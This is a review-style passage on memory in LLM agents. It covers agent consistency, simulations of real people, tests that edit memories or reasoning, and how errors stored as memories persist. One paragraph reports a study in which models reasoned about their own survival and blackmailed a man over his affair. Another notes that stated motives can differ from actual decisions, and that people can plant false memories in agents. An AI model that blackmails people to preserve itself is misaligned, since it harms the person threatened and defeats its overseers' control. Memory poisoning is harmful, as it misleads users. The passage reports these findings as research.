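In *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025) compared what agents said about themselves with what they did in conversation. They gave each agent a demographic profile and surveyed it alone about a topic, such as taxes or Coca-Cola versus Pepsi. The survey measured its opinion and its openness to persuasion, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Pairs of agents then discussed the topic, and another model scored how much they agreed, also from 1 to 5.

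At first sight the agents were consistent. With Gemma-3-12B, average agreement fell from 3.76 for pairs with identical opinions to 1.90 for pairs with opposite ones. Closer tests gave stranger results:

- Two agents who both liked something reached an agreement score of 4.8, but two who both disliked it reached only 2.6.
- An instruction to take a firm stance raised agreement by 0.20 between agents with opposite opinions, when it should have lowered it.
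- Among pairs with opposite opinions, the agents least open to persuasion agreed the most.

The researchers tested nine models, and at most one passed each of these closer tests. The scoring may explain part of the first result, because a judge could mistake shared hostility towards a topic for disagreement between the speakers. The models were also small, with at most 12 billion parameters. Still, the second and third results resemble Isabella's difficulty saying no, and each conversation looked natural on its own.

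These agents had no memory streams, so faulty recall can't explain their inconsistency, and better retrieval alone probably wouldn't fix it. A stored record of an agent's opinions might help it stick to them, but only if the model acted on that record.

### Likeness to real people

Park and colleagues simulated 1,052 real Americans in a study first released as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. Unlike the fictional Klaus Mueller, these agents could be compared with the people they simulated. Interviews with the participants served as the agents' memories, and the main test was the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey.

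When the participants repeated the survey two weeks later, they gave the same answer 79.5% of the time, so their own consistency is a sensible benchmark for a simulation. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that the original interview-based agents matched participants' answers 85% as often as the participants matched their own.

That ratio is less impressive than it sounds, because giving everyone the most common answer to each question also scores high. In the revised study, Claude Opus 5.5 reached 69.4% accuracy with full interviews, which is 87% of the participants' own consistency of 79.5%. The most common answers would be right 59.3% of the time, or 75% of that consistency. It is more informative to measure how much of the gap between 59.3% and 79.5% a simulation closes. Interviews closed half of it, and adding the participants' answers to other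 survey questions raised accuracy to 72.8%, closing two thirds.

These memories did make the simulations more individual. A simulation given only demographic facts agreed with the person it represented 61% of the time, and with a generic simulation that had no information about the person 75% of the time. With the interview and survey answers in the prompt, agreement with the person rose to 73% and agreement with the generic simulation fell to 64%.

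Some distortions shrank but did not disappear. Simulated survey answers varied only 70% as much as real ones when the model had demographic facts, and 87% as much when it had the interview and survey answers. In five psychology experiments, the median factor by which the simulations exaggerated effects fell from 8.2 to 4.9, so a researcher who used them to plan an experiment would still recruit far too few people.

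The memories did not help predict choices about real money. Participants played five economic games, in which they decided, for example, how much money to share with another player. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographic facts and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, while participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The simulations chose whatever earned the most money more often than people do. Someone's account of their values may reveal little about how they act when generosity costs them money, or the model may fail to infer their behavior from that account.

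The study tests likeness more strictly than any of the other studies tests its own standard, but it covers only separate answers and choices. The simulated participants weren't run over several days, and they didn't form new memories or talk to each other. One could match 70% of someone's survey answers and still drift, as Isabella did, if it spent a week in Smallville.

### From a convincing agent to a valid simulation

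Most researchers who simulate societies don't have such data, and many rely on weaker checks. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed 35 simulations with interacting language-model agents. In 22 of them, the main check was subjective, such as a judge's opinion of the agents or a loose resemblance to a known social pattern, and 15 of those used no other kind. Twelve relied mainly on comparisons with data from people, and only one on internal consistency. Smallville's two evaluations are also subjective by this definition.

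Resemblance to a known pattern is also weak evidence because language models are trained on the scientific literature, as Larooij and Törnberg point out in the later version of their review, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (2025). A simulated crowd may behave as textbooks describe because the model has learned the textbook result, rather than because the agents' interactions produced it.

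Comparisons with human data can also expose differences that an observer would miss by checking only whether an effect appears. OASIS, one of the reviewed simulations, reproduced the herd effect on Reddit, in which an early like or dislike influences later readers, but its agents followed the herd more than people do.

*Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) warns against treating believable agents as proof that a whole simulation is sound. Individually convincing agents can still produce an unrealistic society if they are all slightly too agreeable. A simulation can also match group averages without modelling anyone's memories. The European study used no interviews or individual records for training, yet it correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model that used demographics.

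Park and colleagues did not compare Smallville with a real town. They confirmed that the agents who knew about Isabella's party had actually heard about it, but they had no figures for how quickly such an invitation spreads among 25 real neighbours.

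## Do agents act on the memories and thoughts they are given?

The characters of Smallville gave less believable interview answers when the software hid their reflections. The reflections were therefore useful, but this doesn't prove the model used their content, because a longer prompt might have produced fuller answers whatever it contained. Researchers can test this by changing a memory, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the agent behaves differently.

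### Changing one memory and nothing else

Suppose Rajiv's prompt contains the memory that Sam Moore is running for mayor, and a researcher replaces Sam's name with Maria's. If Rajiv now says that Maria is running, the model took the name from the memory. If he still names Sam, either the model ignored the memory or another part of the prompt also named him. The test compares the probabilities of the agent's possible answers under two prompts,

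$$\pi_\theta(a \mid I, o, m) \quad \text{and} \quad \pi_\theta(a \mid I, o, m')$$

where the instruction $I$ and the present situation $o$ stay the same and $m'$ is the altered memory. Because the software draws each answer at random, one answer from each prompt isn't enough. The difference between the two prompts has to be larger than the usual variation between repeated answers to one of them.

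A memory is useful if the agent does better with it than without it, which is separate from whether the agent acts on it. The false memory about Maria would change Rajiv's answer without being useful. A memory can also help when the model doesn't use its content. For example, a heading about lessons from similar tasks might make the model more careful.

### Full logs and short lessons

*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, applies this test to agents that do tasks. The researchers tested four memory systems with 13 language models in nine environments, including Wikipedia questions, competition mathematics, household chores and online shopping. ExpeL gives an agent full logs of similar successful tasks and lessons drawn from past attempts. Dynamic Cheatsheet keeps hints and partial solutions to reuse, ReasoningBank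 supplies only lessons, and G-Memory supplies both logs and lessons to a team of agents.

The researchers altered these memories in five ways:

| Change | Raw logs | Condensed lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Remove the text but keep its heading | Remove the text but keep its heading |
| Shuffled | Put the steps of each log in random order | – |
| Irrelevant | Substitute logs of unrelated tasks | Substitute statements on an unrelated subject |
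| Corrupted | – | Damage important words |
| Filler | – | Substitute meaningless symbols |

In one log, an agent searches for each of two men to find out which died first, then gives its answer. The shuffled version starts with the message that the answer is correct, followed by the answer and then the searches.

Altering raw logs often changed the success rate a great deal, while altering lessons usually changed it little. These are some of the results, in percent:

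| Environment and model | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-235B | Example logs written by people become irrelevant | 78.4 | 47.8 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-235B | The agents' own logs become empty | 78.4 | 71.6 |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5.2 | The steps of the agents' own logs are in random order | 75.4 | 47.0 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-235B | Symbols replace the lessons | 78.4 | 77.6 |
| HotpotQA, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Any of the four changes to lessons | 53 | 47 to 56 |

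Of the 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, Qwen3-235B completed one fewer when symbols replaced the lessons and 41 fewer when it had irrelevant example logs. People had written those examples, so the largest drop in the table doesn't concern the agents' own experience. Emptying the agents' own logs led to nine fewer completed tasks, and some of that drop could be chance.

GPT-5.2 completed 38 fewer tasks when its agents' own logs were out of order. This is good evidence that the model used the order of the steps, but the drop doesn't measure how much the original logs helped. A log in which the answer comes before the search may mislead an agent into finishing too early, so the agent could do worse than with no log at all.

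Altering the lessons still had small or inconsistent effects in ReasoningBank, which supplies no logs, and the agents sometimes did slightly better with the altered lessons. The researchers used ReasoningBank to check whether lessons seemed unimportant only because the logs beside them already contained everything the agent needed. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and two Qwen models on websites for shopping, administration, discussion and maps.

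### Why a lesson might have little effect

One of the three causes the researchers propose is that lessons are often vague or unsuited to the current task. They looked at web tasks that an agent completed without lessons but failed with them. In one, a user asked for the names and prices of Anker chargers. The agent had a lesson about what to do when a search finds nothing, and it told the user there were no Anker chargers in the results. Without the lessons, it pressed Enter to run the search and listed chargers priced from $8.99 to $59.99.

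Another of their examples is less convincing. A user asked what refund to expect for an order cancelled in 2022. With lessons, the agent gave the total of an order from October 2022, and the grader marked this as a failure. Without lessons, it gave $365.42 for a different order, and the grader accepted the answer. But another example in the same paper dates the second order to May 2023, so the accepted answer was probably wrong. Some of the failures the researchers attribute to lessons may therefore be grading errors.

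Another proposed cause is that the model's output depends mostly on the latest steps of the current task. The researchers calculated how sensitive the output was to small changes in the numbers that represent the words in each part of the prompt. In Qwen3 models doing household tasks, the lessons had little influence by this measure, the raw logs had moderate influence, and the steps of the current task had the most. But the researchers measured this just before the agent's final action. If a lesson had led the agent to the right cupboard several steps earlier, its influence would be counted as coming from the steps of the current task.

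The remaining cause is that a model can do some tasks without any memory. On 100 questions that each required several facts from Wikipedia, Qwen3-32B got 62 right with its memories intact. It got between 63 and 65 right after every change, whether the researchers altered the logs or the lessons. On a second set, its score of 48 fell to between 43 and 47, which is within the range of chance for 100 questions. (The paper is inconsistent about HotpotQA, which also consists of Wikipedia questions. It lists HotpotQA among the tasks where memory matters little, but elsewhere reports that removing raw logs substantially lowered scores on it.)

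### What an unchanged success rate can hide

An agent can behave differently and still have the same success rate. Let $g$ be the number of tasks that the agent solves only with altered lessons, $l$ the number it solves only with the original ones, and $n$ the total. The success rate then changes by

$$\Delta = \frac{g-l}{n}$$

If, out of 100 tasks, replacing the lessons turns 12 failures into successes and 12 successes into failures, $\Delta$ is zero even though 24 outcomes changed. Some outcomes would change by chance in any rerun, but the Anker example suggests that the lessons also cause some of these changes. An agent might also reach the same result by a longer route or describe it in different words, and a success rate would not show either difference.

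*Bridge Evidence* (2026) tests how a single search result affects the steps that an agent searching for documents takes afterwards. The researchers delete one of ten search results, keep everything before that step identical, and rerun the agent from there. They conclude that a document's usefulness when judged on its own doesn't predict its effect on the rest of the search. For example, a document that doesn't contain the answer might still supply a name that the agent needs for its next search.

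The changes to lessons were also rather easy to ignore. One substituted lesson, that art expresses human creativity and emotion, had no bearing on a search for a person. In the printed example of a corrupted lesson, error markers replace only a few words of the advice to look up an exact name, so the model could still follow most of it. A harder test would substitute a plausible lesson that recommends the wrong action.

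Agents do follow lessons of that kind. GPT-5.4 looked for a frame in a puzzle that had none, and an ALFWorld agent failed a task because of a false lesson about a lit lamp. These cases are compatible with the ICML results if most lessons have little effect on the success rate but a few strongly affect particular tasks.

### A test for Klaus's reflections

Park and colleagues' interviews came close to this kind of test because the versions of each character differed only in which memories the software could retrieve. With reflections, Klaus chose a different companion and the characters gave more believable answers, so condensed memories seem to have mattered more in these conversations than in most of the tasks.

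Hiding a reflection, like the empty condition, can't show whether the model used the reflection's content. A researcher could test this by replacing "Klaus is dedicated to his research" with a statement that he has grown tired of it, leaving his observations unchanged, and asking about his plans for next year. If he still spoke keenly about his research, his observations and character description would probably be influencing his answer more than the reflection.

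The result would likely depend on the reflection. The reflection that Klaus and Maria share an interest in research is more specific than most task lessons, so it gives the model something definite to use. During a conversation, the other speaker's last remark might matter more than the reflection, as it may have when Isabella went along with the idea of a Shakespeare reading.

If reflections usually have little influence, a mistaken one will do less damage than a designer might fear, and correcting it will also help less.

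### Choosing memories by their effect on the answer

The same kind of intervention can also help choose memories. Srivastava (2026), in *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, tested this on CAUSAL-LOCOMO, a set of 87 questions he built from the long LoCoMo conversations. Each question comes with a handful of memories, for a total of 89 useful, 348 irrelevant and 54 harmful ones. GPT-5 wrote the harmful memories to be plausible but misleading, for example by giving a wrong date or confusing two people.

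For each candidate memory $m_i$, the model answers the question without any memory, with $m_i$, and with an altered version of $m_i$. If $s$ is the score of an answer, the method computes

$$\mathrm{Utility}(m_i) = s_{\text{with}} - s_{\text{no}}, \qquad \mathrm{Stability}(m_i) = s_{\text{with}} - s_{\text{altered}}$$

It selects the memory if utility is above zero and stability is at least zero. For example, if the model scores 0.4 without the memory, 0.9 with it and 0.8 with the altered version, utility is 0.5 and stability is 0.1, so it selects the memory.

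The "stability" score measures how much the answer depends on the original version of a memory. The name is misleading, because a memory gets a high score when altering it removes its benefit, whereas Srivastava describes the score as a check that the benefit survives small changes. Stability averaged only 0.027 for useful memories, compared with a utility of 0.307, so the altered versions must have kept most of the information that mattered.

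GPT-4.1 then answered each question from the selected memories. A good answer in this table is one that scored at least 0.7 out of 1, and the counts follow from the percentages in the paper:

| Method | Average score | Good answers, out of 87 | Harmful memories selected, out of 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection by effect | 0.846 | 71 | 0 |
| Reflections | 0.845 | 69 | 47 |
| Search by embedding | 0.839 | 68 | 53 |
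| Graph search | 0.824 | 66 | 51 |
| Summary of all memories | 0.723 | 51 | 54, in summarized form |
| Full conversations | 0.515 | 19 | – |
| No memory | 0.429 | 3 | 0 |

Selection by effect produced only three more good answers than an ordinary search by embedding, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Its advantage in avoiding harmful memories was much larger, but the software filtered them out using labels that marked them as harmful. The method also scored each trial answer against the correct one, which an agent in use wouldn't have. Srivastava acknowledges that a practical version would need to predict a memory's role instead of reading it from a label.

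The result for ordinary search is more informative about how models use memories. Ordinary search put a harmful memory into the prompt for 53 questions and left 34 without one. GPT-4.1 gave 68 good answers, so at least 34 of them came from prompts that contained a harmful memory, presumably because those prompts also contained a useful one.

Harmful memories lowered the score by only 0.033 on average when the researcher tested them alone. But the model rarely had a good answer without memory, so a false memory could not lower the score much. Testing memories one at a time also misses those that help only in combination, like Tom Moreno's memories of the party and of the conversation he planned to have there.

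The poor result for full conversations is partly due to how Srivastava built the test. More than half of the questions concern dates, and the useful memories already contained explicit dates in place of expressions such as "yesterday". A model reading the original conversations had to work out the dates itself.

Selection by effect also needs far more computation. With five candidates, the model runs twelve times for each question, including the final answer. An agent in Smallville would first need an ordinary search to narrow its memory stream to a few candidates. It would also need a way to score remarks that have no correct answer, such as John's question about his son's music.

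### Swapping one thought for another

Researchers can alter an agent's private thought in the same way as a memory if the software generates the thought in one call and pastes it into the prompt for the next. *Computation, Not Memory* does this with small models in a file-management task. The agent must move unlocked files to an archive without touching locked ones. Messages report that a file's lock has changed but not whether the file is now locked, so the agent has to work that out from earlier events.

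The researchers made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file started out locked. They had the model reason about each history, then swapped the reasoning within each pair. Given the reasoning for the locked history, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 pairs. Given the reasoning for the unlocked history, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs, almost as often as it moved the file when it was unlocked (45). When the researchers changed the history but kept the reasoning, the action changed in at most two pairs.

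The content of the reasoning mattered, not just its length. In a related test, Qwen3-8B broke the rule about locks in 49% of its attempts to move or delete a file without reasoning, 47% when dots of the same length replaced the reasoning, and 6% with its own reasoning. Even with an accurate table of every file's lock in the prompt, it broke the rule in 32% of attempts.

In just one pair, editing only the sentences about locks in a finished thought changed whether the model moved the file. The action seems to depend more on the plan the model reaches than on the facts that led to it. If the same is true of generative agents, a designer who corrects a false fact in a thought should also regenerate the rest of it. *Project Ariadne* (2026), a framework for testing agents, likewise reruns the agent from the point where it replaces a step with a contradictory thought.

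One exception was pairs where the file's lock had changed once since the start. In these pairs, exchanging the reasoning still redirected Qwen3-8B but had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model from the same developer.

The same study tested old notes that later events had made false. In 75 cases, a note correctly recorded that a file was unlocked, and then a message announced that its lock had changed. Without new reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file 31 times if it could see the note and 10 times if it couldn't. With the note and new reasoning, it did so 21 times, so reasoning again reduced the harm from the outdated note but didn't remove it.

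These results come from two small models doing tasks, but Liu and colleagues built a tool that would allow a similar test in conversation. Users can watch an agent's thoughts form during a chat, delete one, or force the agent to voice it. The tool is meant for exploring how the agents work, but a researcher could delete the thought about a morning run and see whether the agent still brings up running when the others discuss the weather.

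### Reasoning inside a single generation

Reasoning is harder to test when the model writes its thoughts and its answer in one continuous generation, because it may settle on an answer before it finishes explaining it. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio et al., 2026) measured how likely the final answer was after each step of reasoning. Models often reached a stable answer in a single step, well before the reasoning ended, and the later steps didn't change its probability. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy.

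*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) points out that deleting one step may also have no effect because the model can recover the same information from the other steps. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't prove that the deleted step was unimportant. Similarly, Rajiv might still name Sam after one memory is deleted because another memory mentions him.

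In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) avoided some of this uncertainty by using puzzles where they could predict the effect of each change. The model had to follow a chain of two to six facts about made-up words and write down each step. When the researchers changed the word in one step, Qwen3-4B's final answer changed to the predicted one in 88.2% of cases.

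They then left the text unchanged and altered the model's internal activity at the same step, using values from a run where that step had a different result. The answer changed as predicted in 76.9% of cases. They conclude that editing the text overstates how much the answer depends on the reasoning. But the model needed the original fact in the prompt to solve the puzzle, and altering the internal activity for that fact changed the answer in only 83% of cases. Much of the gap may therefore come from the limits of altering internal activity.

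A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, relied on its written steps less as the puzzles got longer. The internal method changed its answer in 68% of two-step cases and 30% of six-step cases. Both models had to look up every link in the chain, which made their written steps very useful. A remark to a neighbour needs much less working out, so a model might write a thought that has little effect on what it says.

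A model can also state a motive that has little to do with its decision. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied four models in a scenario where the model can blackmail a man by threatening to reveal his affair. When the reasoning included a sentence about the model's own survival, the researchers removed it, generated the rest of the reasoning many times, and kept the versions in which the idea didn't return. Removing these sentences had almost no effect on what the models went on to do, while removing sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect.

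How researchers edit a thought also affects the result. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by adding sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concern. Sentences written by hand or copied from other reasoning had little effect on the final decision, but those the model generated at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail altogether. Pasted text often looked out of place, and the model ignored it or soon reversed it. The exchanged thoughts in the file task may have been so effective because the same model had written them for an almost identical history. Error markers and strings of symbols are much less natural, which may be another reason altered lessons had so little effect.

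A thought can pass on the influence of information it doesn't mention. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They chose 40 pieces of reasoning that led to this answer without mentioning the hint, then pasted growing portions of each into a prompt that contained no hint. The longer the portion, the more often the model gave the professor's answer. Similarly, a false memory could influence a generative agent's private thought, which could then influence the agent's next remark even if the software had removed the memory from the prompt.

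## What happens when an agent's own outputs return as memories

A false memory can change what an agent says, and the software then stores what the agent said as another memory. In the notation used for memory conditioning, this adds a second step:

$$M_{t+1} = M_t \cup \{o_t, a_t\}$$

The memory store $M$ saves both the agent's output $a_t$ and the observation $o_t$, and a later search can return either. If an output contains a mistake, the agent can retrieve it a week later and read it as part of its own past.

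### How a remark becomes a fact

An invented example shows how this could happen to Klaus, who is researching gentrification. Suppose the researchers wrote in his description that he moved to the town for college. On Monday, Maria Lopez asks whether he grew up nearby. The software fails to retrieve the sentence about his move, and the model makes up a plausible answer, that he grew up two streets away. On Wednesday, Maria asks what his street was like before the rents went up. Her question closely matches Monday's answer, so the software retrieves that answer, and Klaus tells her about a bakery that closed when he was ten. On Friday, the software prompts the model for reflections, and the model writes that Klaus studies gentrification because it changed the street where he grew up, citing both conversations.

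The citations are accurate, since Klaus did say these things. His stream now has three memories that support the false claim and one that contradicts it, and each retrieval of a supporting memory resets its recency. Isabella's interest in English literature may have grown in a similar way from her own polite replies.

Anyone who interviewed Klaus on Saturday would find him believable and coherent. A designer might not object, since novelists also make up a character's childhood as they write. But the same process would be a serious fault in an agent that represents a real person or keeps records for one.

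### Confusing its own words with someone else's

Klaus's mistake would be easier to contain if the model could reliably distinguish what it had made up from what it had been told. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this ability in six models, using word pairs whose second word came from either the researchers or the model. When the models had little to remember, they recognised their own words almost perfectly. After a delay, they did better with words from outside, though not reliably. According to the paper, a chatbot with this weakness will treat its own mistakes as facts the user provided.

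The software that writes memories can also mistake the assistant's own statements for facts about the user. In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) built conversations between an assistant and 20 invented users, with about 1,500 exchanges each. The assistant sometimes says something plausible but false about the user, and the user doesn't confirm it. In one example, the assistant says that the user's friends Linda and Mark were supportive. The user thanks it and mentions Linda and Joseph, but the stored memory names Mark.

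Five memory systems ignored between 45% and 81% of these false claims. Memobase ignored the most, but it stored only 15% of the true facts it should have kept. MemOS ignored the fewest and stored 74% of the true facts. A system can avoid most false memories by storing very little, so the share of false claims it ignores is hard to interpret without the share of true facts it stores.

### Copying past solutions

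The loop is easier to see in agents that do tasks, because researchers can check each output against a right answer. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three such agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini. EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records, AgentDriver plans a car's path over the next few seconds, and the CIC-IoT agent identifies attacks in network traffic. Before each task, the software retrieves one to four similar past tasks with the agent's solutions and puts them in the prompt as examples.

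The more closely a new task resembled a recalled one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the recalled output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following, and they found the same pattern with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Some of the resemblance would appear without any copying, since similar questions tend to have similar answers. (The paper's appendix also says that the measure for AgentDriver compares the agent's path with the correct one instead of the recalled one. If that isn't a slip, it measures accuracy.)

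Changing the stored solutions gives better evidence that the agents copied them. When the researchers added random errors to AgentDriver's initial examples, its success rate dropped rapidly within 500 tasks. They also reran the agent with the same recalled tasks but replaced its own paths with correct ones. The agent did better, and if it had been storing everything, the gap widened as it completed more tasks.

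Copying makes the choice of what to store important. The researchers started each agent with 100 to 180 examples and compared four policies for adding more:

| What the software adds to memory | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every output | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Outputs that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Outputs that match the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

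EHRAgent and AgentDriver performed worse when they stored everything than when they learned nothing from experience. Storing only correct outputs was the best policy for EHRAgent, AgentDriver and the CIC-IoT agent, and AgentDriver kept improving as its memory grew. The CIC-IoT agent's results varied much less between policies, so the choice of policy matters more for some tasks than others.

Compared with a fixed memory, the language-model judge nearly doubled EHRAgent's accuracy but slightly worsened AgentDriver's performance. For EHRAgent, the judgment was only the model's own signal that it had finished the task. This added 1,781 records to memory, but the agent answered only about 750 questions correctly, so more than half of those records must have been wrong. The memory still helped, perhaps because a finished program with a wrong answer is a better example than one that never finished.

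Xiong and colleagues call the strictest policy human evaluation, but they simulated the human by checking outputs against the right answers. A conversational agent seldom has right answers to check against. Nobody has a list of correct replies to Maria's question about where Klaus grew up, and a model that checked his Thursday reply would find two conversations in his memory stream that supported it.

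### How long a planted mistake lasts

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, followed single mistakes through conversations between an assistant and a simulated user. They wrote 144 conversations of 15 turns each, on topics such as the user's plans, preferences and routines. For the third turn, they prepared two versions of the assistant's reply that were as alike as possible, except that one contained a false statement.

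A mistake can affect later replies by two routes. The software may store it, or the user may believe it and ask the next question on a false assumption, as Maria did when she asked about Klaus's street. To separate the routes, the researchers chose independently which version of the reply the memory software received and which version the simulated user saw. This produced four versions of every conversation. If $\bar{Y}$ is the share of conversations in which the mistake shows up later, the effects are

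$$\text{memory} = \bar{Y}_{ec} - \bar{Y}_{cc}, \qquad \text{question} = \bar{Y}_{ce} - \bar{Y}_{cc}, \qquad \text{total} = \bar{Y}_{ee} - \bar{Y}_{cc}$$

The first subscript shows whether the memory software received the correct reply ($c$) or the erroneous one ($e$), and the second shows the same for the user. Each conversation then continued freely.

When the researchers asked directly about the false statement one round later, the mistake appeared 94.4 percentage points more often for Qwen2.5-7B and 76.7 points more often for OLMo3-7B than in conversations without that statement. In ordinary replies, this difference, called the total effect, fell from 58.4 points after one round to 4.0 after twelve for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 64.2 to 6.7 for OLMo3-7B.

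The mistake often remained in storage after it had disappeared from the assistant's ordinary replies, and a direct question could still bring it out. Someone reading only those replies would think the assistant had recovered. The replies may have improved partly because the conversation had moved to other subjects, just as Klaus would stop mentioning his childhood street if nobody asked about it.

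The memory route generally had the larger and longer-lasting effect. The sum of the two routes' effects was usually greater than the total effect, probably because a mistake that has already arrived by one route does little further damage when it arrives by the other. The study covers only conversations in which the false statement reached memory, 125 for one model and 120 for the other, so it doesn't show how often an assistant's mistakes reach memory.

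How long a mistake stayed in storage depended on the kind of memory. In the main experiment, the software rewrote a single memory after every round, and mistakes gradually dropped out. When it instead kept each exchange as a separate entry, as a memory stream does, the mistake stayed. However, rewriting can also damage useful lessons.

Rewriting an agent's memory doesn't always remove false claims, even when the agent sees evidence against them. In *KEEPER*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) examined an agent that does simulated science tasks. Its memory is a short text that a model rewrites after every action. At one point, the memory placed the agent in a bathroom and recorded that a metal pot contained an unknown substance. The latest observation showed a kitchen and an empty pot. The model corrected the room but kept the claim about the pot, and the claim remained through further rewrites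 even though the agent repeatedly observed that the pot was empty.

The claim about the pot became vague and then disappeared, but the model never wrote that the pot was empty. The model also corrected its mistake about the room, then got the room wrong again. Choi and colleagues chose this episode afterward because it showed the problem, so it shows that such errors can persist, but not that they often do.

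Stored errors can also make a wrong answer look well supported. In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) planted 133 wrong values in the memory of an assistant that answers questions about long conversations with text and images. By the end of the conversations, 80% of them were still in memory. The assistant gave a wrong answer in 45% of cases, compared with 2% when the researchers only reordered the sentences in the same records. In 97% of the wrong answers, it quoted the faulty record as evidence.

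The wrong value raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when no other record contained the right one, but by only 10 when other records or images still supported the right answer. This is a reason to keep several independent records of anything important. Klaus has only one sentence about moving to the town for college, so a single false remark can easily outweigh it.

People can also deliberately plant false memories in an agent, which may then repeat and store them as it does its own mistakes.

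### From a rule to an action to a new rule

Deleting a false memory may not keep it from returning if the agent has already acted on it. Suppose a household agent has stored a rule to search the cupboards before using the microwave. It follows the rule, and the software logs that it searched the cupboards first. Later, a model reads that log and derives the same rule again, even if someone has deleted the original.

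Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. They propose keeping the raw logs but treating every rule as temporary. For each new task, their software retrieves logs of similar tasks. It either gives them to the agent unchanged or has a model turn them into guidance about what to copy, what strategy to follow or what to avoid. It chooses among these options by how well each worked on similar earlier tasks. After the task, the software discards the guidance and stores only the log and the result.

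The researchers compared this design with three kinds of permanent memory: raw logs, condensed rules, and both together. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks and then attempted new tasks with its memory frozen. These are the final success rates, in percent, averaged over three runs:

| Model and tasks | Raw | Condensed | Joint | Temporary guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
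| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 52.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
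| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |

Temporary guidance averaged 59.9%, compared with 53.5% for raw logs, 49.3% for joint memory and 49.0% for condensed rules. Adding rules to the logs lowered the score in seven of nine cases and raised it in the other two, Gemma on WebShop and ScienceWorld. On ScienceWorld, Gemma also scored higher with joint memory than with temporary guidance, but by less than the variation between runs. Without any memory, Gemma scored highest of the three models, so it may have written better rules or been better at ignoring bad ones.

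The paper's title somewhat overstates the result. Agents with no memory averaged 40.6%, so every kind of memory helped on average. Even joint memory beat no memory in eight of the nine rows.

To isolate the effect of keeping the guidance, the researchers also ran a version that wrote guidance in the same way but stored it for later tasks. With Llama on ALFWorld, success fell from 54.7% to 26.7%, slightly below the 29.3% achieved with no memory. Success also fell in the other three settings, by 3 to 12 points.

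These results show that stored guidance can do harm, but the harm could come simply from agents reusing bad rules. There is weaker evidence that bad rules also lead to new bad ones. The researchers flagged a rule as harmful if the agent's success rate was at least five points lower on tasks where it recalled the rule than on tasks where it didn't. They then examined newer rules derived from logs of tasks where the agent had a flagged rule in its prompt. In most of the six settings, these newer rules were more likely to be flagged themselves, by as much as 55 points.

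This is only an association. Hard tasks have low success rates, so rules that the software recalls mainly for hard tasks will often be flagged, as will new rules drawn from those tasks. The analysis doesn't check whether an old rule and a new one contain the same mistake, and the paper doesn't report how many rules were in each group.

A small test on AppWorld also raises doubt about whether wrong rules in memory perpetuate themselves. Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 40% of 30 tasks with correct rules in its prompt, 23% with no rules, and 20% with deliberately wrong ones, so the wrong rules made a difference of about one task. This fits other evidence that agents often pay little attention to condensed lessons, and a rule that doesn't affect what an agent does can't return to memory through the agent's actions. Raw records may be riskier than condensed lessons, since the agents that Xiong and colleagues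 studied copied past solutions closely.

### What the remedies need and what they cost

Selective storage needs a judge that can recognise a bad output before the software stores it. Deletion can wait for evidence, because a record shows its worth each time the agent uses it. Xiong and colleagues tested two rules for deleting records. One removes any record that the software has hardly recalled over the last 200 to 300 tasks. The other removes a record that the software has recalled at least five times or so if the agent did badly, on average, when using it. These are the success rates, in percent, when the known answers or a language model decided both what to store and which results were bad:

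| Records deleted | EHRAgent, known answers | AgentDriver, known answers | CIC-IoT, known answers | EHRAgent, model judge | AgentDriver, model judge | CIC-IoT, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
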